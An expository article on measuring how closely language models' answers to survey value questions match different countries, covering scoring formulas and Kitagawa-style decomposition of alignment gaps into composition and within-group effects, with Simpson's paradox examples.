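# Separating composition effects from genuine group differences in value alignment scores

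## How value alignment scores are computed and compared between groups

A value alignment score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that measures how closely a language model's answers to questions about values match those of a person or group. A language model is the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many people turn to these systems for information and advice, so researchers want to know whose opinions the output resembles. They usually give the model questions from an existing public survey, compare its answers with those of the people who took the survey, and repeat the comparison for each country or social group in the data. An alignment gap is the difference between two groups' mean scores for the same model.

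"Alignment" has a narrower meaning here than in AI safety generally, where it usually concerns whether a system does what people intend. A high score means only that two sets of answers agree, which is not always good. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave the example of a model that matches a group's racist views. They offered their measure as a way to probe model behaviour, not as a target for developers to maximise.

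### The surveys

Three survey programmes supply most of the human answers. The World Values Survey has asked people about religion, family, politics and ethics since 1981. Its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, covers 66 countries and regions, with national random samples of roughly 1,000 to 3,200 people. An eighth wave began in January 2024. The European Social Survey, which began in 2001, uses strict random sampling and, in nearly every country, an hour-long face-to-face interview. Its eleventh round covered 31 countries in 2023 and 2024. The nonpartisan Pew Research Center runs the American Trends Panel in the United States and the Global Attitudes surveys abroad.

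All three release microdata, meaning files with one record per respondent that include the person's answers, age, education, religion and other characteristics. The World Values Survey promised free downloads without registration when it announced its seventh wave in *3,...2,...1...We are LIVE!* (2020). The European Social Survey allows any not-for-profit use, and its current file, *ESS11*, hosted by the Norwegian agency Sikt, requires only a login. Pew publishes respondent-level files for much of its research, after a delay, to anyone with a free account, according to its page for *American Trends Panel Wave 164*. Microdata matter because country averages alone do not show whether graduates in one country answer like graduates in another.

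### Putting the questions to a model

Different ways of getting an answer from a model can measure different things. Santurkar and colleagues formatted each survey question as multiple choice and recorded the probability the model assigned to each option letter as the next piece of text. They set aside the "refused" option and rescaled the other probabilities to sum to one, which produced a distribution over answers from a single query. This works only where a developer exposes those probabilities, and it can produce very lopsided distributions. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, asked a model from the AI company Anthropic whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, and the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. Among people, 41.2% in the United States and 83.08% in Russia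 chose the economy.

A second technique is to collect written answers and count them. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put European Social Survey questions to ten commercial models 20 times each, in English, asking for a whole number on the survey's own scale. They took each model's most frequent answer as its position. Because models sometimes refuse, they kept only the questions that all ten had answered. This excluded eight questions, mostly on controversial topics or specific institutions, so the scores don't measure alignment on those questions.

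The third technique is to have the model write out a whole distribution, such as 31% for option 1 and 4% for option 2. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) used it in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* because earlier work had found it more accurate at reproducing human distributions. However, their prompt tells the model to base the percentages on its "understanding of how humans may respond", so the resulting score arguably measures what the model has learned about public opinion more than the positions it would state when asked directly.

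Choices like these can change scores by more than the differences under study. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared American respondents with a small Mistral model that reasoned before each answer. The mean squared difference from the American averages was 0.022 when the model's answers were sampled repeatedly, but 0.188 when only the output of greedy decoding, which always picks the likeliest word, was used. By the same measure, Germans and Iranians differ by 0.069. The ordering of countries seems less sensitive to such choices than the scores themselves. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the answer options and changed the worked examples in their prompt, each model's country scores still correlated with the original ones at 0.966 or higher. It therefore makes sense to compare two countries within one study, but there is very little point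 in comparing a score of 0.86 from one paper with 0.70 from another.

### Scoring one respondent at a time

The person-level score starts from a single respondent and a single question. In the version of Wightman and colleagues, with $a_{p,q}$ for person $p$'s answer to question $q$, $a_{m,q}$ for the model's answer and $R_q$ for the number of answer options,

$$A_{p,m,q} = 1 - \frac{|a_{p,q} - a_{m,q}|}{R_q}.$$

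One European Social Survey item reads: "The government should take measures to reduce differences in income levels." Answers run from 1 (agree strongly) to 5 (disagree strongly). Suppose a respondent picks 4 and the model's most frequent answer is 2. The answers are two steps apart on a five-option scale, so the alignment score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

Other researchers divide by the number of options minus one, which is the largest distance the scale allows. The same pair of answers then scores 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. With $R_q$ in the denominator, two people at opposite ends of a five-point scale still score 0.2, so the score never reaches zero. Every gap on such a question is also four fifths of its size under the other convention. On a scale from 0 to 10, which has eleven options, gaps shrink by only one eleventh. Both versions assume that the step from "agree strongly" to "agree" is as long as the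 step from "agree" to the middle of the scale.

Averaging over the question set $Q$ gives each person one score per model, and averaging those over the members of a group $G$ gives the group's mean:

$$A_{p,m} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} A_{p,m,q}, \qquad A_{G,m} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{p \in G} A_{p,m}.$$

The second average is usually weighted. Some kinds of people are more likely to answer surveys than others, so survey organisations supply weights that make each kind's share of the sample match its share of the national population.

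### Scoring whole distributions

Early value alignment scores were computed for groups rather than individuals. OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, the two 2023 datasets that later work followed, both use what can be called pooled-distribution scores. The researcher combines a group's answers into one distribution (the percentage who chose each option) and then measures how far it is from the model's distribution.

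OpinionQA is the work of Santurkar and colleagues. It holds 1,498 questions from 15 American Trends Panel polls, with answer distributions for the American public and for 60 demographic groups within it. Their score for a model distribution $D_m$ and a group distribution $D_G$ is

$$\mathcal{A}(D_m, D_G) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{\mathcal{WD}(D_m(q), D_G(q))}{N_q - 1}\right),$$

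where $N_q$ is the number of options without the refusal and $\mathcal{WD}$ is the 1-Wasserstein distance. This distance is the least work it takes to turn one distribution into the other, if moving a share of the answers by one step on the scale costs that share. They chose it because survey options have an order. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is nearer to them than one that answers "not at all", and many common measures of distance miss this.

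GlobalOpinionQA, from Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, carried the idea across borders with 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. Its score is one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, again averaged over questions. For a model distribution $P$ and a country distribution $C$ with midpoint $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + C)$,

$$JSD(P, C) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}KL(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}KL(C \,\|\, M)}, \qquad KL(P \,\|\, M) = \sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i}.$$

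The quantity $KL$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another. It is asymmetric and has no upper limit. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (2020) notes that the Jensen-Shannon distance is symmetric and stays between 0 and 1. However, this distance ignores any order among the options.

For example, suppose the model puts all its weight on option 2 of the income question, and a country splits evenly between options 2 and 4. Half the answers have to move two steps to match the model, so the Wasserstein distance is 1 and the OpinionQA score is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The Jensen-Shannon distance is about 0.56, which gives a score of 0.44. If the half that chose option 4 had chosen option 3 instead, which is closer to the model's answer, the OpinionQA score would rise to 0.875, but the Jensen-Shannon score would stay at 0.44.

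It is less clear whether the choice of measure changes the conclusions of a real study. Liu and colleagues found that scores from three measures, including Wasserstein and Jensen-Shannon, correlated highly for every model they tested. Libovický, who used smaller models and a different pair of measures, found a correlation of only 0.465 across his set-ups.

In the 2023 results, the one model that Durmus and colleagues tested gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. That finding is mainly of historical interest because it applies to that year's models, but later studies have continued to use the method. *CultureBank* (2024) reused the Jensen-Shannon score to judge models prompted to answer as someone from a given country would. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Asian public opinion, still pools weighted respondents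 into one distribution per question before comparing them with a model.

Durmus and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that pooling responses into a national average hides the variety of opinion inside the country. The published data have the same limit. According to Anthropic's *Dataset Card for GlobalOpinionQA* (2023), the file lists the percentage of respondents in each country who chose each option for each question. It has no individual responses, so nobody can use it to compare the model with older or more religious people in a country.

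### A country ranking and two ways to read it

In a study published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, for example, Liu and colleagues put 144 World Values Survey questions to eight models, the newest of them GPT-5, and scored each model against 66 countries and regions with the OpinionQA formula. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, the United States scored highest at 0.8972, followed by Chile at 0.8948, then Slovakia, Mongolia, Northern Ireland and Canada. Egypt scored lowest at 0.7855, about 0.11 below the United States. The next lowest were Myanmar at 0.7881, then Libya, Bangladesh, Jordan and China. The top and bottom of the ranking were much the same for the other models.

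Liu and colleagues suggest that the gap of 0.11 arises because the abundance of English and Spanish text online pulls models towards the views of the countries that write it. This may well be part of the explanation, but they did not test it against training data, and some of their results fit it poorly. Slovakia and Mongolia score surprisingly high, and China scores low with a model that handles Chinese well. They also noticed that models score higher with countries whose answers are close to the average of all countries, which would raise some countries' rankings regardless of language.

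Even if the training-data explanation is right, the gap between countries' scores has two possible explanations. Suppose that graduates and less religious people agree with the model more than others do, wherever they live. A country with more of these people will then score higher, even if similar graduates in different countries agree with the model equally. The gap would reflect the model's tilt towards certain kinds of people and how many of them live in each country. Alternatively, an Egyptian and an American of the same age, education and religiosity may agree with the model to different degrees, in which case the gap would persist even if the two populations had the same make-up. This difference could come from history, institutions, media or the way people use answer scales. Both explanations could be partly true, and the ranking of countries is consistent with either.

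### The accounting identity

Person-level scores make it possible to tell the two apart, thanks to a piece of arithmetic. Sort the respondents of country $c$ into categories $k$, such as graduates and non-graduates, so that everyone falls into exactly one. The country's mean score is the sum of all its members' scores divided by their number, and the sum can be taken category by category. This gives

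$$\bar{A}_c = \sum_k s_{ck}\,\bar{A}_{ck},$$

where $s_{ck}$ is the share of the country's people in category $k$ and $\bar{A}_{ck}$ is their mean score. The list of shares is the country's population mix.

In a hypothetical country, 40% of people are graduates, with a mean score of 0.70, and 60% are non-graduates, with a mean of 0.60. The country's mean is 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.64. A second country has the same mean for each category but only 20% graduates, so its mean is 0.62. A third country has 40% graduates, but its graduates average 0.68 and its non-graduates 0.58, so its mean is also 0.62. The second country's mean is 0.02 lower than the first's entirely because it has a smaller share of graduates, while the third's is lower by the same amount entirely because people in each category score lower. These two causes can't be told apart from the country means alone.

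The identity holds for any set of categories, however fine, including combinations such as religious graduates under 40. It requires no causal assumptions. If the country mean uses survey weights, the shares and category means must use them too. Respondents with no recorded education must either have their own category or be excluded from every part of the calculation. Wightman and colleagues could adjust for population mix in their European data because they had a score for every respondent, and most of the differences between countries remained after the adjustment.

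A model's distance from the pooled distribution of several groups need not equal the average of its distances from each group, so pooled scores generally can't be broken down into averages of group scores. The 0.11 gap between the United States and Egypt is a difference between two pooled scores. To separate composition effects from genuine group differences in that gap using averages, a researcher would have to score each respondent individually from the World Values Survey's microdata.

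## The composition effect and the within-group effect defined

Demographers faced the same problem when comparing death rates. A district with many old people has more deaths per head than a young district, even if people of each age are equally healthy in both. In December 1843 the English reformer Edwin Chadwick proposed comparing districts by the average age of the people who died there. A few weeks later, an actuary named Neison replied that this average did not measure health, because no two districts had the same age structure. He calculated what each district's average would have been if it had London's age structure. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, begin their history of direct standardisation with Neison's paper.

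Applied to alignment scores, standardisation means recomputing a country's mean as if it had a chosen reference mix. If $r_k$ is the share of category $k$ in that mix, the standardised mean of country $c$ is

$$\bar{A}_c^{(r)} = \sum_k r_k\,\bar{A}_{ck}.$$

People in each category keep the mean score they have in country $c$, and only the shares change. Take two hypothetical countries:

| | Share of graduates | Graduates' mean score | Non-graduates' mean score | Country mean |
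|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 60% | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.680 |
| Country B | 20% | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.604 |

The alignment gap is 0.076. A has more graduates, and its graduates and non-graduates both score higher than B's. If half the people in each country were graduates, A's mean would be 0.67 and B's would be 0.64, a gap of 0.03. The countries' graduates differ by 0.02 and their non-graduates by 0.04, so the standardised gap lies between those figures, depending on the share of graduates in the reference mix.

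### Adding and subtracting a counterfactual mean

Standardisation shows how much of a gap remains once the mixes match. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method that also measures how much of the gap comes from the difference in mixes. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, describe the method's goal as dividing the difference between two groups' rates into differences in their specific rates and differences in their composition.

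The derivation needs only one new quantity, the mean of an imaginary country with A's mix and B's scores. In the example this is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.58 = 0.652. Adding this mean to the gap and subtracting it again changes nothing, but it lets us group the terms. With subscripts $a$ and $b$ for the two countries,

$$\bar{A}_a - \bar{A}_b = \underbrace{\sum_k (s_{ak} - s_{bk})\,\bar{A}_{bk}}_{\text{composition effect}} + \underbrace{\sum_k s_{ak}\,(\bar{A}_{ak} - \bar{A}_{bk})}_{\text{within-group effect}}.$$

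The composition effect is the part of the gap that comes from different population mixes, here 0.652 − 0.604 = 0.048. The within-group effect is the part that comes from people of the same category scoring differently in the two countries, here 0.680 − 0.652 = 0.028. Demographers often call the within-group effect a "rate effect", and *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) uses the term "covariate effect" for the composition effect.

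Kitagawa worked with rates, such as the proportion of people who died, and Oaxaca and Sierminska treat a yes-or-no outcome as a condition of the original method. However, the algebra above requires only that a country's mean be a weighted average of its category means, which is as true of alignment scores as of death rates. Das Gupta (1993) decomposes average earnings in the same way in *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a manual for the US Census Bureau. Because the calculation uses only the category shares and means, a research team could publish those and let others decompose its gaps without releasing anyone's individual answers.

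### Which scores and which mix to hold fixed

The imaginary country could equally well have B's mix and A's scores. Its mean would then be 0.640, the composition effect 0.680 − 0.640 = 0.040, and the within-group effect 0.640 − 0.604 = 0.036. The composition effect is smaller this time because graduates outscore non-graduates by 0.12 in B but by only 0.10 in A. A difference of 40 percentage points in the share of graduates changes the mean by 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.048 at B's scores and by 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.040 at A's.

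Kitagawa avoided choosing between the countries by averaging both the scores and the mixes:

$$\bar{A}_a - \bar{A}_b = \sum_k (s_{ak} - s_{bk})\,\frac{\bar{A}_{ak} + \bar{A}_{bk}}{2} + \sum_k \frac{s_{ak} + s_{bk}}{2}\,(\bar{A}_{ak} - \bar{A}_{bk}).$$

This symmetric version gives a composition effect of 0.044 and a within-group effect of 0.032. The within-group effect is the gap that remains when we standardise both countries to their average mix of 40% graduates.

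Kitagawa also developed a three-part version. It starts from one country, changes the mix and the scores separately, and puts whatever is left over into an interaction term:

$$\bar{A}_a - \bar{A}_b = \sum_k (s_{ak} - s_{bk})\,\bar{A}_{bk} + \sum_k s_{bk}\,(\bar{A}_{ak} - \bar{A}_{bk}) + \sum_k (s_{ak} - s_{bk})(\bar{A}_{ak} - \bar{A}_{bk}).$$

In the example, the interaction is 0.4 × 0.02 − 0.4 × 0.04 = −0.008. It is negative because A's lead over B is smaller among graduates, and A has a larger share of graduates than B.

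| Version | Question | Composition effect | Within-group effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's scores, A's mix | How much would B's mean rise if B had A's share of graduates? How much would A's mean fall if its people scored like their counterparts in B? | 0.048 | 0.028 | none |
| A's scores, B's mix | How much would A's mean fall if A had B's share of graduates? How much would B's mean rise if its people scored like their counterparts in A? | 0.040 | 0.036 | none |
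| Symmetric | How large would the gap be if only the mixes differed, at average scores? How large would it be if only the scores differed, at the average mix? | 0.044 | 0.032 | none |
| Three-part, starting from B | How much would B's mean rise if B took on A's mix alone, or A's scores alone? How far is the sum of those changes from the whole gap? | 0.048 | 0.036 | −0.008 |

Statisticians disagree about whether to report the interaction as a separate term. Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, defends doing so by comparing the interaction to instant coffee. The drink needs both powder and water, so it would be arbitrary to credit the pleasure of drinking it to either one. In Naszodi's census data on how often Romanian couples had the same level of education, adding the interaction to the effect of people's preferences changed that effect from negative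 to positive for 1977 to 1992.

Das Gupta takes the opposite view, using the American birth rate as an example. It fell from 19.435 births per 1,000 people in 1940 to 15.899 in 1988, a drop of 3.536. With 1940 as the standard, lower birth rates among people of the same age and sex account for 2.940 of the drop and the changed age and sex structure for 0.620. Together these exceed the actual drop by 0.024, and this excess is the interaction. The symmetric version subtracts half of it from each effect, giving 2.928 and 0.608. Das Gupta argues that the interaction appears only because someone chose 1940 as the standard, without good reason.

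For comparisons between countries, Das Gupta's argument seems stronger to me than the coffee analogy.

Naszodi's version does not depend on whether the mix or the scores changed first, but it still depends on the starting point. Starting from A instead of B, the three parts of the gap are 0.040, 0.028 and +0.008, so the interaction changes sign. With two dates, the earlier one is a natural starting point. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026), for example, starts from 2021 when it splits the change in American job adverts' exposure to AI. Two countries have no such order, so the symmetric version is a sensible default, with the two one-sided versions reported next to it as a range. In the example, the composition effect makes up between 53% and 63% of the gap.

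Percentages like these can mislead when the two effects have opposite signs. Between 2005–2009 and 2020–2024, the rate of dengue fever in Thailand rose by 24.58 cases per 100,000 people. According to *Epidemiological shift in age distribution of dengue in Thailand, 2005–2024*, changes in risk at each age added 43.91 (178.7% of the rise), and changes in the age structure subtracted 19.33 (−78.7%). If the composition effect is negative and larger than a positive within-group effect, the overall gap has the opposite sign from the gap within categories, as in some cases of Simpson's paradox.

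A comparison of 30 countries involves 435 pairs. If each pair has its own average mix, the within-group effects for A against B and B against C need not add up to the one for A against C. Using a single reference mix for all the countries avoids this problem. *Stillbirth rate trends across 25 European countries between 2010 and 2021* uses Kitagawa's symmetric formula to compare each country with the cross-country average. *Group-Level Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) uses the combined mix of the groups as its reference. But a combined mix is close to that of the largest group. If A had nine times as many people as B, 56% of the combined population would be graduates, and the within-group effect would be 0.029 instead of 0.032.

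### Education gaps, explained variance and sampling error

The composition effect is the difference in alignment between graduates and non-graduates, which is 0.12 in B, multiplied by the difference between the two countries' shares of graduates. It is easy to confuse with the first of these differences, but it is zero if both countries have the same share of graduates, however much graduates and non-graduates differ. It also can't be larger than the difference between the highest and lowest category scores that the researcher holds fixed.

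This limit is useful with real data. In the European scores of Wightman and colleagues, averaged over ten models, the largest difference between categories of any one variable was 0.051, which separated Protestants from both Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. Sweden's mean score was 0.0896 above Bulgaria's. Even if every Swede were Protestant and every Bulgarian Orthodox, religious denomination could account for only about 0.051 of that gap, assuming each denomination's score in both countries matched its Europe-wide score. Several variables together could account for more.

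Education also may not cause the difference between graduates and non-graduates, because people who go to university may already differ from those who don't. If B expanded its universities until 60% of its people had degrees, the new graduates, who would otherwise have been non-graduates, might not score 0.70. Here, "effect" means only a term in a sum. Das Gupta warns that such effects "do not necessarily imply any causal relationships", and *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer’s disease* likewise describes Kitagawa's decomposition as arithmetic that identifies no mechanism by itself.

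The share of individual variance that education explains is another distinct quantity. It is the variance between the education categories divided by the total variance of individual scores. In B, the variance between the two categories is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.12² ≈ 0.0023. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, their total variance is 0.01, and education explains 23% of it. If the standard deviation is 0.20, education explains less than 6%. The composition effect is the same in both cases because it depends only on shares and category means.

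Das Gupta gives an example of a variable that matters for individuals but not for a gap. Race would probably help to predict which Americans are poor, but if the racial mix hardly changes between two years, it can't explain much of the change in the poverty rate. For the same reason, a high share of explained variance in an alignment study is not evidence of a large composition effect. Wightman and colleagues analysed explained variance and the composition effect separately.

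If each country's survey has 1,000 randomly chosen respondents and scores within each education category have a standard deviation of 0.10, the symmetric composition effect of 0.044 has a standard error of about 0.003. Larger surveys would reduce this sampling error, but not the difference between 0.040 and 0.048, which comes from the choice of whose scores to hold fixed.

A composition effect also differs from the error that survey weights correct. If 30% of B's respondents were graduates when the true share is 20%, B's unweighted mean would be 0.616 instead of 0.604. A composition effect comes from a difference in the makeup of the populations themselves, so it would remain even if everyone in both countries answered the survey.

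### How finer categories change the split

Keiding and Clayton retell an early warning that the choice of categories can reverse a comparison. In 1882 the Danish economist Harald Westergaard asked whether doctors died more often than other men. His data included 341 deaths among Danish doctors between 1815 and 1870. At the death rates of Danish men of the same ages, he would have expected 301, which suggests that doctors were unhealthy. But most doctors lived in Copenhagen or provincial towns, where death rates were higher. When Westergaard used separate rates for Copenhagen, the towns and the countryside, the expected number for the same doctors rose to 392, which made them look relatively healthy.

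The same thing can happen to countries A and B. Suppose that a researcher now divides graduates and non-graduates into secular and religious people and finds the following:

| Category | Mean score in both countries | Share of A's people | Share of B's people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular graduates | 0.74 | 48% | 12% |
| Religious graduates | 0.64 | 12% | 8% |
| Secular non-graduates | 0.66 | 24% | 16% |
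| Religious non-graduates | 0.56 | 16% | 64% |

These figures reproduce every number in the original example. A's graduates still average 0.72 and B's 0.70, but they differ only because 80% of A's graduates are secular, compared with 60% of B's. People in each of the four categories score the same in both countries, so the within-group effect is now zero and the composition effect accounts for the whole 0.076 difference.

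Finer categories can also raise the within-group effect and lower the composition effect. Suppose instead that 40% of A's people and 60% of B's are secular, among graduates and non-graduates alike, and that secular people outscore religious people by 0.10 in both countries. B's larger secular share raises its average by 0.02 relative to A's at each education level, so comparing people by education alone understates B's deficit. B's graduates score 0.04 lower than A's graduates of the same religiosity, and its non-graduates score 0.06 lower than their counterparts in A. The symmetric within-group effect rises from 0.032 to 0.052, and the composition effect falls from 0.044 to 0.024. A researcher with data only on education cannot determine which of these situations is real.

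The difference between A's graduates and B's graduates is itself an alignment gap, so it can have its own composition effect. If the researcher leaves a variable out of the categories, any composition effect it produces is counted in the within-group effect. Adding a variable changes the split only if, among people with the same education, it is related to alignment and is distributed differently in the two countries. If a single category contains everyone, the entire gap is within-group. "Within-group" therefore always means within particular categories, and researchers should name them when they report a result, as in "0.032 within education categories".

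Westergaard advised subdividing the data until further division no longer changed the result. This is a reasonable check, but it works only for variables that the survey recorded, and the groups soon become too small. Five variables with four categories each produce 1,024 combinations. The European Social Survey's eleventh round has 50,116 respondents in 30 countries, or about 1,670 per country, which is fewer than two per combination. Some combinations will have respondents in one country but none in the other. The comparison then lacks overlap, and the formula has no score to use for the missing group.

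Small categories also make the estimate less precise. For a fixed reference mix, the variance of the estimated within-group effect is

$$\sum_k r_k^2\left(\frac{\sigma_{ak}^2}{n_{ak}} + \frac{\sigma_{bk}^2}{n_{bk}}\right),$$

where $n_{ak}$ is the number of A's respondents in category $k$ and $\sigma_{ak}^2$ is the variance of their scores, with the same notation for B. Karl Pearson and J. F. Tocher published a similar formula for death rates in 1915. The worst case is a category that is common in the reference mix but rare in one country's sample. If four respondents with a standard deviation of 0.10 represent such a category, their mean has a standard error of 0.05, which is larger than either effect in the original example.

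### Identical mixes, identical scores

Suppose that 40% of people in both A and B are graduates and all the category scores stay as they were. The means are then 0.660 and 0.628. Every version of the decomposition gives the same answer, because every term that contains a difference in shares is zero. The composition effect is zero, and the within-group effect is the whole gap of 0.032. A and B could still differ in their mix on another variable. If the differences in religion in the table above caused the gap in scores, the within-group effect would disappear once the researcher added religion to the decomposition.

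Large differences can also be hidden when the mixes are identical. Suppose 40% of people in both countries are graduates, but A's graduates score 0.74 and its non-graduates 0.58, while B's score 0.68 and 0.62. Both countries now average 0.644. The composition effect and the within-group effect are both zero, although graduates agree with the model more in A and non-graduates more in B. The within-group effect is an average, so differences in opposite directions cancel out. As Keiding and Clayton report, Kitagawa warned that "no single summary statistic" could replace a detailed comparison of the specific rates. For alignment scores, that means publishing the gap for each category together with the total.

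In the opposite case, the mixes differ but the group scores do not. If graduates score 0.70 and non-graduates 0.58 in both countries, with the original shares of graduates, the whole gap of 0.048 is a composition effect in every version. The gap is still real, because a person picked at random in B agrees with the model less, on average, than a person picked at random in A. The decomposition shows that graduates and non-graduates differ by the same amount in both countries.

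Different education mixes don't always produce a composition effect, even when scores vary with education. Suppose that in both countries people with basic schooling score 0.58, people with secondary schooling 0.64 and graduates 0.70. If A's population is split 30%, 40% and 30% across these levels and B's is split 10%, 80% and 10%, both countries average 0.64. A's extra graduates offset its extra people with basic schooling, so the composition effect is zero.

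## Simpson's paradox in alignment comparisons

One country can have a higher mean alignment score than another even though its people score lower in every category. This happens when the composition effect is opposite in sign to the within-group effect and larger in magnitude. The reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines as an association that emerges, disappears or reverses when a population is divided into subpopulations.

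The name comes from a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. In one of his examples, 20 of 40 treated patients and 6 of 12 untreated patients recovered, so the treatment looks useless. But when the rates are calculated for men and women separately, each is about four percentage points higher with treatment. Men recovered more often than women, and they made up 7 of the 12 untreated patients but only 13 of the 40 treated ones. This raised the untreated group's overall recovery rate enough to hide the benefit.

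The benefit vanishes in Simpson's combined figures but does not turn into harm. Karl Pearson and colleagues (1899) and Udny Yule (1903) had also described associations that disappear. According to Judea Pearl's *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (2013), Cohen and Nagel were the first to note a full reversal, in 1934, and Blyth first called it a "paradox" in 1972. Yule's name is now attached to the case in which subgroups show no difference but the totals do. For example, people who sleep in their clothes wake up with more headaches than others, but not more than people who drank the same amount the night before. An alignment gap that is entirely a composition effect is of this kind.

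### A leads overall and trails in both categories

Take a new pair of hypothetical countries:

| | Share of graduates | Graduates' mean score | Non-graduates' mean score | Country mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 60% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.672 |
| Country C | 20% | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.644 |

A leads by 0.028 overall, yet its graduates trail C's graduates by 0.02, and its non-graduates trail C's non-graduates by 0.02 as well.

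To find out when this can happen, let $m$ be the mean score of C's non-graduates, $d$ the lead of graduates over non-graduates (0.12 in both countries) and $w$ the amount by which A trails in each category. With $s_a$ and $s_c$ for the shares of graduates, the two country means are

$$\bar{A}_a = m - w + s_a d, \qquad \bar{A}_c = m + s_c d,$$

and the gap between them is

$$\bar{A}_a - \bar{A}_c = (s_a - s_c)\,d - w.$$

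A therefore leads overall only if $(s_a - s_c)\,d > w$, meaning that the difference in mix multiplied by the difference in scores between the categories exceeds the within-group deficit. Here 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.048, which is more than 0.02. When the deficits vary between categories, A still leads only if the composition effect exceeds the size of the within-group effect.

If we keep all four category scores and C's mix as they are and change only A's share of graduates, we get every version of the paradox, along with some cases that are not paradoxical at all:

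| A's share of graduates | A's mean | Gap (A minus C) | Compared with the gap of −0.020 in each category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.612 | −0.032 | Larger |
| 20% | 0.624 | −0.020 | The same |
| 30% | 0.636 | −0.008 | Smaller |
| 36.7% | 0.644 | 0 | Vanishes |
| 60% | 0.672 | +0.028 | Reverses |

Some statisticians use the name "amalgamation paradox" for any case in which the overall difference lies outside the range of the differences within categories, which would include the rows for 10% and 30%. It is better to keep "reversal" for a change of sign. Adjusting for education changes the size of the gap in most country comparisons, and calling each of these a Simpson's paradox would make a routine result sound alarming.

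The inequality also shows that a reversal is impossible if the two countries have the same mix, or if graduates and non-graduates score the same, because its left side is then zero. *Can you Trust the Trend?* (Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman, 2018) derives the same two necessary conditions for trends in general. Because two shares can't differ by more than 100 percentage points, a reversal also requires $d$ to be larger than $w$, which means that A's graduates must outscore C's non-graduates. If every category in A scored lower than every category in C, no mix could put A ahead.

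Full reversals seem to be uncommon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman in which less than 3% of random tables showed a reversal. But data from national populations are not random, and a researcher can keep dividing people in different ways until a reversal appears.

The size of the gap matters more in practice. If the score differences between a variable's categories are about the same in each country, no single variable in the European data could account for all of Sweden's lead over Bulgaria, let alone reverse it. Composition could more easily explain the gap between countries that are close together in a ranking. The United States led Chile by only 0.0024 in the ranking for DeepSeek-R1. Those were pooled-distribution scores, which can't be decomposed in this way, but a small difference in composition could produce the same gap between person-level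 means. If graduates outscored non-graduates by 0.05, a difference of five percentage points in the share of graduates would be enough.

### Admissions to Berkeley in 1973

The most famous real case comes from the University of California, Berkeley. For the autumn of 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied to its graduate programmes. According to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*, it accepted 44% of the men but only 35% of the women. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell showed in *Science* in 1975 that most of this difference came from where people had applied. The figures for the six largest departments, which the University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* reprints from a statistics textbook, are as follows:

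| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Male applicants | Female applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Just over half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted more than 60% of applicants of either sex, but only 7% of the women did. The other women applied to departments that admitted at most 37% of applicants of either sex.

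The University of Pennsylvania also reports admission rates standardised to the combined mix of applicants, which are 39% for men and 43% for women. Standardising turns the men's lead of 15 percentage points into a lead of about 4 points for women.

Adjustment reverses the average difference, but men still had the higher rate in departments C and E. Nearly all of the women's adjusted lead comes from Department A, where the 108 women did much better than the men. If we leave it out and standardise the other five, the differences roughly cancel out and both rates are about 33%. The adjusted figures are therefore not evidence of a general preference for women.

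### Covid-19 deaths in Italy and China

The second case compares countries, so it is closer to an alignment study. By 9 March 2020, 4.4% of Italy's confirmed Covid-19 patients had died. The figure for China, from a study published in February, was 2.3%. Yet von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf (2020) pointed out in *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates* that Italy had the lower rate in every age group from 10 upwards, and that neither country had recorded a death among younger children. Among patients in their seventies, the rate was 6.4% in Italy and 8.0% in China. Italy's total was higher because about 41% of its confirmed patients were 70 or older, compared with 12% of China's.

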